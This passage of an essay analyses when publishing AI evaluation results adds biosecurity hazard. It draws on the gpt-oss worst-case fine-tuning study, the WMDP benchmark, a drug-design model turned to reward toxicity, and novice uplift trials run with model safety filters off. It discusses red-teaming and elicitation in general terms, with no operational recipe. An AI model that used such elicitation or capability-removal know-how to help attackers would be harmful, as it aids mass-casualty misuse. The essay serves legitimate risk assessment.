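The most common mistake in judging availability is probably to assume that one's own knowledge is widespread. Nonlinear's notes call this the "typical mind fallacy". Experts are prone to it because the people they talk to share their knowledge. Experts also know which terms to search for and which sources to trust, so information that took them years to learn seems quick to find.

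In the milk case, Detlefsen said the scenario was not new, since government scientists had studied it in the 1950s and the Food and Drug Administration had raised it with the industry in 2002. He conceded, however, that two of the most relevant studies were not publicly available. People in the trade had known about the danger for years, but a member of the public could not have looked up what they knew.

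According to the notes, many would-be attackers are unsophisticated. An idea that seems obvious to a specialist may never occur to a typical criminal, who could still learn it from someone else. For example, it had long been possible to poison capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller sold in American pharmacies, but cases came all at once after the first was publicised. The notes summarise other people's essays and offer no data on this, so the example shows how this can happen but not how often it does.

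Outsiders can mistakenly treat an idea as dangerous because it is new to them. One essay in the collection suggests that an idea a non-expert developed in a day is probably obvious to experts. A reader replied in an annotation that the experts might have agreed to keep quiet about it. Asking a specialist whether the idea is well known cannot settle this, because the specialist would say yes whether it is public or known only within the field. A search by someone outside the field is better evidence, provided that person does not already know the answer.

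### AI systems as part of the baseline

In the early debate over AI and biological weapons, sceptics argued that a chatbot could not tell attackers anything that a search engine would not. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who replied that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is starkly different from looking for the pieces oneself and probably failing. Of the three meanings of "public", the sceptics meant that the information exists, while Götting was concerned with whether people can find and assemble it.

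AI models therefore lower the marginal hazard of some disclosures and raise that of others. If a model raises the chance that the attacker who needs five facts finds each public one from 80% to 95%, the chance of finding all five rises from 33% to about 77%. A report that lists them all then adds 23 percentage points instead of 67, because the attacker would probably have found them all with the model's help.

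Now suppose that four of the facts are public and the fifth is not. An evaluator publishes the fifth in a technical appendix that one attacker in ten would find without AI. Without AI, the chance of getting all five rises from zero to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 4%. With a model that finds each fact 95% of the time, including the one in the appendix, it rises from zero to 77%, which makes the same appendix almost twenty times as hazardous. This also applies to old publications, so a paper that was safe because nobody read it may not stay safe. The numbers are again invented, but reviewers should probably worry less about restating common knowledge and more about supplying a missing fact, even in an obscure place.

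A reviewer who includes AI models in the search should test ones the attacker can use, with the safeguards the attacker would face. A model may refuse to give information it contains, or give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. The reviewer should also ask about the attacker's goal without naming the finding, because a model that agrees with a question containing the answer might not have supplied that answer otherwise.

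When an evaluation shows that a model gives dangerous help, publishing the model's answer can add to the hazard even if anyone can currently get that answer by asking the model. The developer may fix the model because of the evaluation, and the published answer will then be the easier source.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had to judge the marginal hazard of disclosing whole models. Anyone would be able to download and modify the weights of the two gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an adversary could train the larger model further until it reached the "High" level for biological and chemical or cyber risk, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

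*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI took the role of an adversary and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The altered model performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was itself below the "High" level. The researchers concluded that, compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. The model card reports that on most of the biology evaluations, another open model already scored at or near the same level. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

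Comparing the altered gpt-oss with o3 helps show how dangerous it was, while comparing it with other open models helps show how much danger its release would add. Other open models were the right baseline for the added danger because an adversary could already download and alter them in the same way. An adversary could not do that with o3, so o3's existence did not make gpt-oss any more redundant.

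The study is stronger than a simple search for similar products because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into, as well as the model as released. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its finding covers only "most evaluations", so gpt-oss was ahead on some. Small increases in hazard can also add up under this kind of comparison, because each release that passes raises the baseline for the next.

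The conclusion is also limited to the open models of August 2025, and better ones have appeared since. Open models generally trail closed ones. When only closed models have an ability, their developers' safeguards restrict access to it, so it belongs in the baseline for an attacker who cannot get past those safeguards only once an open model has it too. A reviewer who cites the 2025 result today would need to rerun the comparison with current models.

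OpenAI published an account of the study's approach, which the researchers hoped would help others estimate the harm from future releases, but it did not release the altered models. A reader of the paper learns in outline how to look for the worst case, but would still have to do the training.

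## How specific and usable the description is

The second criterion is actionability, or how directly a reader can turn a description into a working result without filling gaps. Even information that no search turns up may be of little use to an attacker if the report is too vague to act on. In the formula, actionability mostly affects p, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the evaluators publish.

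### A ladder of detail

The more detail a report gives about a method, the less readers have to work out for themselves. As a harmless example, suppose evaluators find a way to make a model fix twice as many software bugs. They could report only the higher score. They could add that they let the model test its own fixes and try again, which reveals the general approach. They could also give the number of attempts, the tools and the wording of the prompt, or post the script that runs the method.

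| Level of detail | What the reader still has to supply | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: the result alone | A method, and everything that follows from it | Teams able to do original research on the problem |
| General approach | The particular choices, such as tools, settings and the order of steps | People trained in the field who can afford to experiment |
| Choices and parameters | A working version built from the instructions | Competent practitioners, including many who could not have found the settings |
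| Working artefact: code, a dataset or an answer key | Access to whatever it runs on, and a use for it | Nearly anyone who can open it and run it |

The ladder measures how complete a description is, not how dangerous it is. For example, a script that calculates margins of error is a working artefact but doesn't help an attacker.

Suppose a report describes the approach but leaves out three settings, each with ten plausible options. A reader who can test only whether the whole method works may need up to 1,000 attempts. A reader who can check each setting separately needs at most 30, and one who is given the settings needs only one. How much protection withholding the settings provides therefore depends on how long each attempt takes. A computer can run 1,000 variations of a prompt overnight, whereas 1,000 laboratory experiments could take years, even for someone with the skill to do them,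 so withholding settings probably gives much less protection in cybersecurity than in biology.

Working artefacts also differ in how easily people can use them. At the National Academies workshop, some participants considered code repositories especially risky because anyone can copy and adapt the code. Others replied that much of it is hard to run, and that making it usable for other people takes money and effort. One participant thought ready-packaged programs were more dangerous, and another thought source code was, because people can use it for purposes its authors never intended. Both could be right about different readers, since novices need a program that already runs, while experts want one they can change.

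### Where the parts of an evaluation fall

Describing the participants normally tells readers only that a task is possible. If a report says that biology undergraduates with no laboratory experience completed a task, readers learn that people with that background can do it, but not how. This might make some readers more likely to try, so it affects the attention hazard more than the chance that an attempt succeeds.

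Publishing a scoring rule can be almost harmless or nearly as revealing as publishing the answers. Stating that two experts marked each response out of ten reveals nothing about the answers. A rubric that awards a mark for each correct intermediate result lets a reader check each stage separately, which in the invented example cuts the search from 1,000 attempts to 30. Evaluators who withhold the reference answers but publish a detailed rubric may reveal more than they realize.

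The text of a task usually describes an obstacle without explaining how to overcome it, so it is no more specific than a general approach. But troubleshooting questions often describe a failed procedure, and the description can include settings that the evaluators would have removed from an answer. Even without an answer key, multiple-choice options narrow the possibilities to four or five.

The elicitation set-up normally belongs with the choices and parameters, but it becomes an artefact if the evaluators release their scripts. Unlike the other parts, such as an answer key, a good set-up could help an attacker with any question they want to ask the model, including questions outside the test, so it may be hazardous even if the evaluators developed it on harmless tasks. The hazard is smaller if the set-up works only with access that the public lacks, such as a version of the model with its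 filters switched off.

The answer key is the most complete part of a test, and if the test is built on real hazardous material, the key is usually the most hazardous part too. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, argues that an ordinary open benchmark on bioterrorism would amount to a public "FAQ". He proposes publishing the questions openly but the answers only as cryptographic hashes. These are strings of characters that are easy to compute from an answer but practically impossible to turn back into one. Experts write the questions and hash their own answers, other experts answer the same questions independently, and an auditor keeps the items on which the hashes agree. A developer then hashes the model's answers and checks whether they match the published hashes.

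Hashing the answers works only for questions with a short, unambiguous answer, because changing a few characters gives a completely different hash. The answer must also be hard to guess. Bricman suggests making the hash so slow to compute that one processor core can compute only about one a minute, which would deter someone working through millions of candidates. With four options, however, someone could find each answer within four minutes on one core. A model that is right only occasionally could also supply a short list of guesses to try. The method therefore suits neither multiple-choice tests nor open-ended tasks resembling real work. Outsiders also cannot check whether the hidden answers are correct.

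### The WMDP benchmark

Another solution is to publish the answers but change the questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. They argued that developers held back research on reducing the risk by keeping their own tests private. They particularly wanted a shared test for "unlearning", a way of removing selected knowledge from a trained model. They count 4,157 multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

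The questions are proxies that test knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge. Some cover a precursor, such as published research that someone would need to understand before attempting something worse. Others cover a neighbouring topic, or one component of a capability that needs several. For some topics the team relied on material that a person with little skill could easily find online, and it left out other topics.

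The team then dropped any question from the set that a specialist flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists checked every question in biology and chemistry, the fields that had raised most of the concerns, and lawyers assessed the whole set against US export controls. In biology, the team removed 122 sensitive questions, about 7% of the removed and remaining questions combined, and kept them as a private test.

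Li and colleagues used the private test to check whether the public questions worked as proxies. Two open models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. After unlearning, the smaller model's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the larger model's from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Scores on the private questions fell similarly. This is good evidence that a public test can stand in for a more dangerous one, at least for these two models and for biology. It doesn't show that the same holds for much stronger models, or for cybersecurity and chemistry, and outsiders cannot repeat the check without the private questions.

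The proxies also have weaknesses as a measurement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have memorised the answers, because many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. A multiple-choice score cannot show whether a model would give useful help during an attack, and a model that scores highly is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. GPT-4 already answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly, which left little room to tell stronger models apart.

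Proxy knowledge was also hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. Unlearning cut the smaller model's score on a standard virology test from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the model lost ordinary virology along with the targeted material. This is partly due to the unlearning method, which Li and colleagues say removed too much. But the result also fits the idea that the questions are close to normal science, which is one reason they were fairly safe to publish.

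Bricman's worry about a public compendium still applies in a weaker form. Anyone can download 1,520 biology questions with their answers, sorted under headings that reflect what specialists consider threatening. Two specialists judged whether each question was harmless, but the filtering did not assess the collection as a whole. The extra hazard was probably small, since the questions were multiple choice and drew heavily on published papers, and researchers gained a common test that they had lacked.

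### A drug-design model turned to toxic compounds

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. The company's software proposed new molecules and normally penalized predicted toxicity. For a Swiss government institute's conference on threats from new technology, Urbina and his colleagues changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Nobody made or tested any of them.

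The commentary disclosed the possibility and the general approach. It withheld details of how the team had scored the molecules, though the peer reviewers could see those details. In the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins adds that the Swiss institute approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers cut further details after the team had already censored itself. Publication took five months.

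*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-discovery methods, describes the result as a warning rather than a recipe. According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, and the danger does not depend on whether these particular molecules were toxic. If that is right, the team withheld the right information, because readers needed only the general approach to understand the warning.

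von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, doubted that there was much to warn about. He wrote that almost anyone who had worked in computational drug design already knew that software built to avoid toxicity could seek it instead. In his view the real obstacles were making a compound affordably and turning it into a practical weapon, and the experiment addressed neither. He also saw little demand for new nerve agents when the existing ones are lethal enough. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes on scientific ethics, made a similar point to Chemistry World.

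If von Csefalvay is right, withholding the details gave very little protection, because people in the field could work them out and people outside it could not make the compounds. Publication would then also have done little harm. His main complaint was about the publicity, which he feared would lead to regulation that hampered research without making anyone safer.

But the idea was probably not obvious to everyone who could have used it. Urbina told Chemistry World that his team saw how to do it within five minutes of discussing the invitation, yet they had built such models for years without thinking of it. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the experiment a fairly natural red-team exercise and was more surprised by the field's shock than by the finding. If an idea is easy to carry out but has gone unnoticed, a report that states only the possibility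 and the approach may create most of the hazard, because a skilled reader needs little else. Such a report also delivers most of the warning. Ekins lists talks and meetings that followed with the White House, the international chemical weapons organisation and other bodies, and a phone call from the FBI, but he still asks whether publication "should have even happened".

Withholding the details also kept readers from checking the claim that drew the most alarm, the prediction of molecules more toxic than VX. Urbina himself expected some of the predictions to be false positives. The reviewers' access to the method gives some reassurance, but readers still cannot tell how large the error might be.

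### Findings that are harmless apart

Both cases involved judging a single publication. A participant at the National Academies workshop gave an example of how this can fail. If one published study shows how to get from A to B, and another about to be published shows how to get from B to C, someone should ask whether getting from A to C is dangerous. Neither study has to be alarming on its own, and the teams may not know about each other.

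The marginal hazard then depends on the order of publication. Suppose that A to C would add 0.01 successful attacks a year and that either half alone would add nothing. The first study has a marginal hazard of zero when it appears, and the second has the full 0.01, even if the first contributed the harder half. This seems unfair to the second team, but it is the correct answer for them because theirs is the only decision still open. A reviewer who looks only at the manuscript will approve both studies, since each adds nothing alone.

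Evaluation reports can combine in the same way. One might describe an elicitation set-up that greatly improves a model's work on harmless tasks. Another, with no details of elicitation, might identify a hazardous task that the same model almost completes. Someone who read both would know to try the set-up on the hazardous task. The evaluators who wrote the first report would have had little reason to ask a biosecurity specialist to review it.

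Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 200 earlier reports, a reviewer has 200 pairs to consider, and 19,900 combinations if the danger could come from the new report and two earlier ones. It is more practical for specialists to list the few capabilities that could do the most harm and the pieces still missing from each, then check whether a new report supplies any of those pieces. The list would be hazardous, so few people could have access to it, and it would miss routes the specialists had not thought of.

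Many of the workshop's participants considered this kind of aggregation a significant risk, and some thought AI systems could increase it. A model that has read both studies might combine them for a user who did not know either existed.

### Whether language models fill the gaps

The ladder assumes that missing details are hard to supply. A language model could make them easier to supply by suggesting plausible settings, writing the missing code or explaining a step that the evaluators left out. This would let a reader do with a less detailed description what used to require a more detailed one.

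Much of the case that AI tools make incomplete descriptions more usable still rests on argument. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025), specialist chemistry software is still restricted by institutional controls and licences, but free language models trained on papers and patents have changed the situation. The article does not measure how much further a novice gets with them. Some participants at the National Academies workshop thought that language models, online computing services and AI design platforms were gradually lowering the expertise that computational tools require. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* makes the related claim that models trained on biological data increasingly predict results that researchers once had to find by trial and error in the laboratory. This reduces the number of attempts needed when a report leaves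 out the settings.

The closest measurements are of performance on whole tasks. In the 2026 computational biology study, the novices who reached expert level with a model's help must have filled some gaps, but their results do not show how well they could restore details deliberately removed from a published method. SecureBio's virology scores have the same limitation, because a model can answer expert questions correctly and still guess wrongly which settings a particular team used.

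Evaluators could test whether a capable model can restore withheld details by giving it the version they intend to publish, asking it to supply what is missing, and comparing its suggestions with the full method. Comparing people who use the same model with people who use only a search engine would show how much of the recovery was due to the model. If the model restores most of the withheld settings, withholding them hinders honest readers and protects very little. The evaluators would have to run the test on a system that does not pass their text to outsiders, and should not count a refusal as a failure to supply the details, because another model might answer.

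Until evaluators run such tests, the best guide is probably how hard the withheld detail was to find. A model can usually guess a standard setting or write routine code because many examples are published. It should have more trouble with a result that took a team months of unpublished trials. Removing the routine details therefore probably protects little if the paper still states the one surprising finding, even in a single sentence.

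## Who could act on the description

The third criterion is who could act on the description. Some actors could not use the method even with the description, and others do not need it. Most of the marginal hazard comes from those in between, so a reviewer has to look for actors who lack little except what the report supplies.

### Skill, resources and intent

Actors differ in skill, resources and intent to cause harm. Most fall roughly into four types. A novice has no relevant training. A trained individual, such as someone with a doctorate in biology, has the skill but usually works with limited money and equipment. An organised group, such as a terrorist organisation, can pool money and recruit people. A state has laboratories, staff and often decades of its own research. These types overlap, and a small state starting from nothing may resemble an organised group.

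Skill and intent seldom occur together. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The average American mass shooter has the intent but no particular expertise. A disclosure is most dangerous when it gives motivated people a skill they lack, so a reviewer who considers only how many people could follow a method will overestimate the hazard.

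Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, said in a RAND podcast (2026) that AI can help someone acquire a biological weapon by lowering technical, operational or motivational barriers. A published description can lower the same barriers, and an attention hazard mainly lowers the motivational one.

### For whom the description is the missing piece

If an attack succeeds only when the attacker knows a workable method, can carry it out, and has the materials and opportunity, its chance of success is the product of those three probabilities. The invented figures below show the effect of a report that gives any reader a 90% chance of knowing a workable method and changes nothing else.

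| Actor | Knows a method without the report | Can carry it out | Has materials and opportunity | Success without the report | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| Trained individual | 20% | 30% | 20% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Organised group | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6% | 13.5% |
| State | 99% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

The state gains nothing because it already knew a method. The novice's chance rises eighteenfold but stays below one in a thousand, because the novice lacked other things besides the method. The trained individual gains 4.2 percentage points and the organised group 7.5. A reviewer who considered only the novice and the state would conclude that the report was harmless.

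A large number of attempts can partly make up for a lack of skill. In this example, about 50 attempts by novices add as many successes as one attempt by a trained person.

AI changes these figures in two opposite ways. The report adds less if a model already gives the novice a workable method, but it adds five times as much as before if the model instead helps with the practical work and raises the novice's chance of carrying it out from 1% to 5%. Evidence that AI helps people with biology is therefore of little use in judging the hazard of a disclosure unless we know which kind of help it is.

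A group may also lack a step that the report does not cover. The sect Aum Shinrikyo made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its members never worked out how to release it effectively, according to David Manheim, a risk researcher interviewed by Transformer. A description of how to make sarin would have helped them little. Transformer adds that most evaluations of AI and biological risk concern making a pathogen, and quotes SecureBio's Jasper Götting as saying that the operational side is less well understood. Reports on that side are rarer, and they could be more hazardous if they reach a group that has already solved the laboratory work.

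Even experts can find it hard to predict which detail will help. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI models as agents, which can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. They asked the models to operate two biological design programs, and varied the biological detail in the requests to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. The added detail helped on some tasks but not reliably, and on one task many models did worse with it. Lee and colleagues think this was because the detail did not address the errors the models were making. The study tested software agents rather than people, but the same reasoning applies to human readers, who gain from an extra paragraph only if it addresses the point where they would have failed.

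### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill learned by doing and hard to convey in writing. It is the main reason to think a published method helps novices little. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan quoted in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The article adds that nobody can learn from a textbook alone why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it next time.

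Acting on the description takes manual skill, such as keeping a sample free of contamination, and judgement, such as guessing the cause of a failed result. Experts often leave their judgement unwritten because nobody has asked them to write it down, but a language model trained on enough papers, manuals and forum posts might supply much of it. It is harder to see how text could supply the manual skill.

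### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known evidence that AI models have acquired this judgement is the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark of difficult troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. The Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while novices using AI models scored 28% and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

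The experts averaged only 22%, partly because of the format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person must mark every true one and no others to score. A question with five statements has 32 possible answers, and someone who judges four of the statements correctly still gets nothing. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for a question they had never seen, and could not consult colleagues as they would in a laboratory. Their score therefore does not mean that virologists usually fail to solve their own problems.

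Published scores are not always comparable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) evaluates the AI model Beam on only the 107 questions that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

A reader who gets stuck on a method and has no mentor can now ask a model that answers written questions better than most experts, at least when an expert has written the question. Hong and colleagues, whose laboratory trial is described below, note that such questions use technical vocabulary and that a novice may not know what to ask. A published set of test questions could supply some of that knowledge, because each question states a problem in the terms that get a good answer. Reviewers therefore have a reason to assess the questions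 separately from the answer key, although the test scores cannot show how large the effect is.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes the largest set of comparisons between novices with and without AI on written and computer-based biology problems. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio gave participants tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with several AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, switching between the two conditions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks.

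Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers' headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, so a reader who takes it as a ratio of scores will overestimate the rise. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. The gain is large, but the written results come from ten people. Some of them may have been better than most at using AI, since some participants in the study had experience evaluating models or writing prompts.

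Novices often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. This gap is not good evidence that published elicitation methods would help novices greatly, because the researchers put each question to the models only once, with no examples or special techniques. A novice could have closed much of the gap by copying the question and trusting the reply. An actor with a real goal does not start with a well-written question, and the study does not show how much elicitation advice would help that person.

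One of the tasks, a long virology design problem, comes closer than any other published result to testing the effect of a method description. The researchers gave both groups the paper that set out the underlying method. Novices then scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, which was not a measurable difference. The researchers think the paper changed the task from finding information to reading it. If so, a good published method may give a novice much of the help that a chatbot would.

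This evidence is weak. About fifteen people did the task, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and they marked the affected part on seven criteria instead of ten. More importantly, nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the result cannot show how much the paper helped. The task also took place entirely on a computer, so it did not test whether anyone could carry out what they had designed.

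### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether AI models help novices do work in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The materials were harmless, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

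The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the comparison is weak evidence, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rate observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

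The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the internet group did, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest reduction in success, no effect, or more than a doubling. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it is better used for planning the next trial than as a finding.

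The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of publishing a method, because the researchers gave participants goals but no protocols. A published description would have spared participants the work of finding a method. The researchers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which real novices lack. In the terms of the invented table, participants had the materials but still had to find the method and carry it out.

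The study also complicates the usual account of tacit knowledge. The researchers expected the cell task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those with only the internet completed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Video can show how a person holds a tube or what healthy cells look like, so it had probably made the task easier to learn before chatbots arrived. A reviewer should therefore treat a film of a procedure as a different kind of disclosure from a written protocol, even if the two contain the same steps.

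Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, largely because they lacked the right information. They had to choose the right fragments and reagents from a list, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### What the transcripts add

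In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

Some novices in the trial failed because they followed a wrong method, not just because they lacked hands-on skill, so a correct written method might have helped them succeed. The disappointing result for AI is therefore no reassurance that publishing a working method would be safe.

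Published methods also have an advantage over a chatbot. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, told the Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help will not know when the advice is bad. An evaluation's answer key largely avoids this problem because specialists have usually checked it.

Better models should reduce that advantage for standard procedures, but they could also help a novice follow an unusual method by explaining the unfamiliar parts. No published trial has measured either effect in the lab with 2026 models. According to the Hindustan Times, Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026, but models will probably have improved again by the time the results come out.

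A clear gain in laboratory skill would not raise the risk of an attack in proportion. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI. These forecasts are opinions, not measurements, but they fit the idea that an attacker needs more than skill.

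### The people in between

All these studies focus on novices, although the invented table suggests that trained individuals and small groups have more to gain from a description. Novices are easier to recruit, and a chatbot might make the most visible difference to them. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told the Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might get more help from AI than novices do.

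The evidence on trained people comes mostly from planning exercises. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped people with doctorates work much faster and write better protocols for complex virology than people who had only the internet. All the protocols still contained critical errors that would have made the experiments fail. Experts are more likely than novices to notice and fix errors in a plan, so these errors probably offer less protection against experts. We don't know how much less, because the experts did not carry out their plans.

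Torres says the field also lacks good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory workers or "AI power users", who are skilled at getting results from models but may know little biology. A power user already knows how to elicit a model's full ability but might gain from a report's biological content, while a biologist might gain from its elicitation method. A reviewer who removes only the biology therefore protects against power users but may still help biologists.

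A trial could measure the effect of a published method directly by giving the method to one group, AI to a second, both to a third, and neither to a fourth. It would use a harmless task and, ideally, recruit trained people as well as novices. But it would need many participants. If 6% of people succeed without help, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%, or about 1,400 in all, nine times as many as Active Site recruited. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, would reduce that number, as would choosing a task that more people can finish.

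## How the hazard changes with time, and what embargoes do

The first three criteria describe a disclosure on the day it appears, and the fourth is how the hazard changes afterwards. A published report stays public permanently, while the model it describes, the defences against misuse and the tools readers have all keep changing. Evaluators who expect a hazard to fall soon can set an embargo, a fixed period during which they hold back a finding or some of its details.

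### How a finding ages

If the developer fixes the weakness, p in the formula falls back towards q, but only as fast as the fix spreads, because a reader who follows the description no longer gets a result on a repaired system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for everyone at once, but a hospital may go on using old software for years. The fix can also reveal the flaw, since a skilled reader can compare the software before and after the repair and see what changed. The hazard can therefore be highest in the weeks just after a fix comes out.

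Other people may find the same thing independently. If attackers do, q rises towards p, because they no longer need the report. If defenders do, they may develop a fix.

A weakness peculiar to one version of a model matters little once the developer has retired that version and nobody can run it, though copies of a downloadable model persist after retirement. Elicitation methods tend to remain useful for longer, because a set-up that drew more out of one model may well work on its successor. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a method stops being hazardous when the model it was developed on is retired.

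Better tools can make old details more useful, which raises p. At the National Academies workshop, Feilim Mac Gabhann warned that low-risk information can become high-risk, and other speakers gave reasons to expect this. Michael Imperiale said that potentially dangerous scientific work costs less than it did decades ago and is open to far more people. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a research funder, said that a technology's risks often become apparent only once people are using it, as when they began making guns with 3D printers.

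Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, asked whether repositories could add a label to a published dataset's record when opinion of it changes. Such labels would help honest users but would also show dishonest ones which old datasets are worth re-examining, so repositories would have to word the labels carefully.

Over time, one part of a report can become less hazardous while another becomes more so. Suppose that in 2025 evaluators published a weakness in a particular model together with a list of the laboratory steps that novices got wrong. The developer has probably replaced the model by now, so the weakness matters less, but the list may matter more because newer models give better advice on the steps where the old ones failed.

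### Half-lives

The best measurements of rediscovery come from software, where companies keep records of who reported which flaw and when. If other people rediscover a finding at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that it is still secret after t years is e^(−rt). The finding's half-life, when this chance falls to one half, is ln 2 / r years, or about 0.69 / r. The average time to rediscovery is longer, 1 / r, because a few findings stay secret for a very long time. The average is the better figure for T in the formula because expected harm adds up over the whole period.

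In 2017 RAND published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of over 200 software flaws unknown to the software's makers (Defense Daily, *RAND Study Finds Zero Day Software Vulnerabilities Lifespan Almost Seven Years*). RAND put the chance of two people finding the same flaw at about 5.7% a year, according to a press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint. At that rate, a second person would find half of the flaws in about 12 years (0.69 / 0.057).

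Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found rediscovery more common. Their aggregate rate was 12.7%, with individual rates ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. They do not describe the 12.7% as a yearly rate in their summary. If it is one, the half-life is 0.69 / 0.127, or about five and a half years.

The paper behind the second figure has been disputed and revised. According to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, the July 2017 version drew on more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% of them within a year. The security blog CyberSecPolitics reports that the paper was partially retracted within days, after the blog's author raised objections. The blog argues that even the remaining numbers could not be right because of confounding variables and statistical flaws. The lower figure comes from the October revision.

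A constant rate fits neither study's data well. At 5.7% a year, a flaw would stay secret for 17.5 years on average, but RAND put the average time from private discovery to public disclosure at 6.9 years. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Android and Chrome came within a month of the first disclosure. This is likely because some flaws are easy to find at a given moment and are found quickly. Several people may be examining the same new code, for example. The remaining flaws are harder to find, so the rate falls. A reviewer who uses a half-life should treat it as a rough average over findings of very different difficulty.

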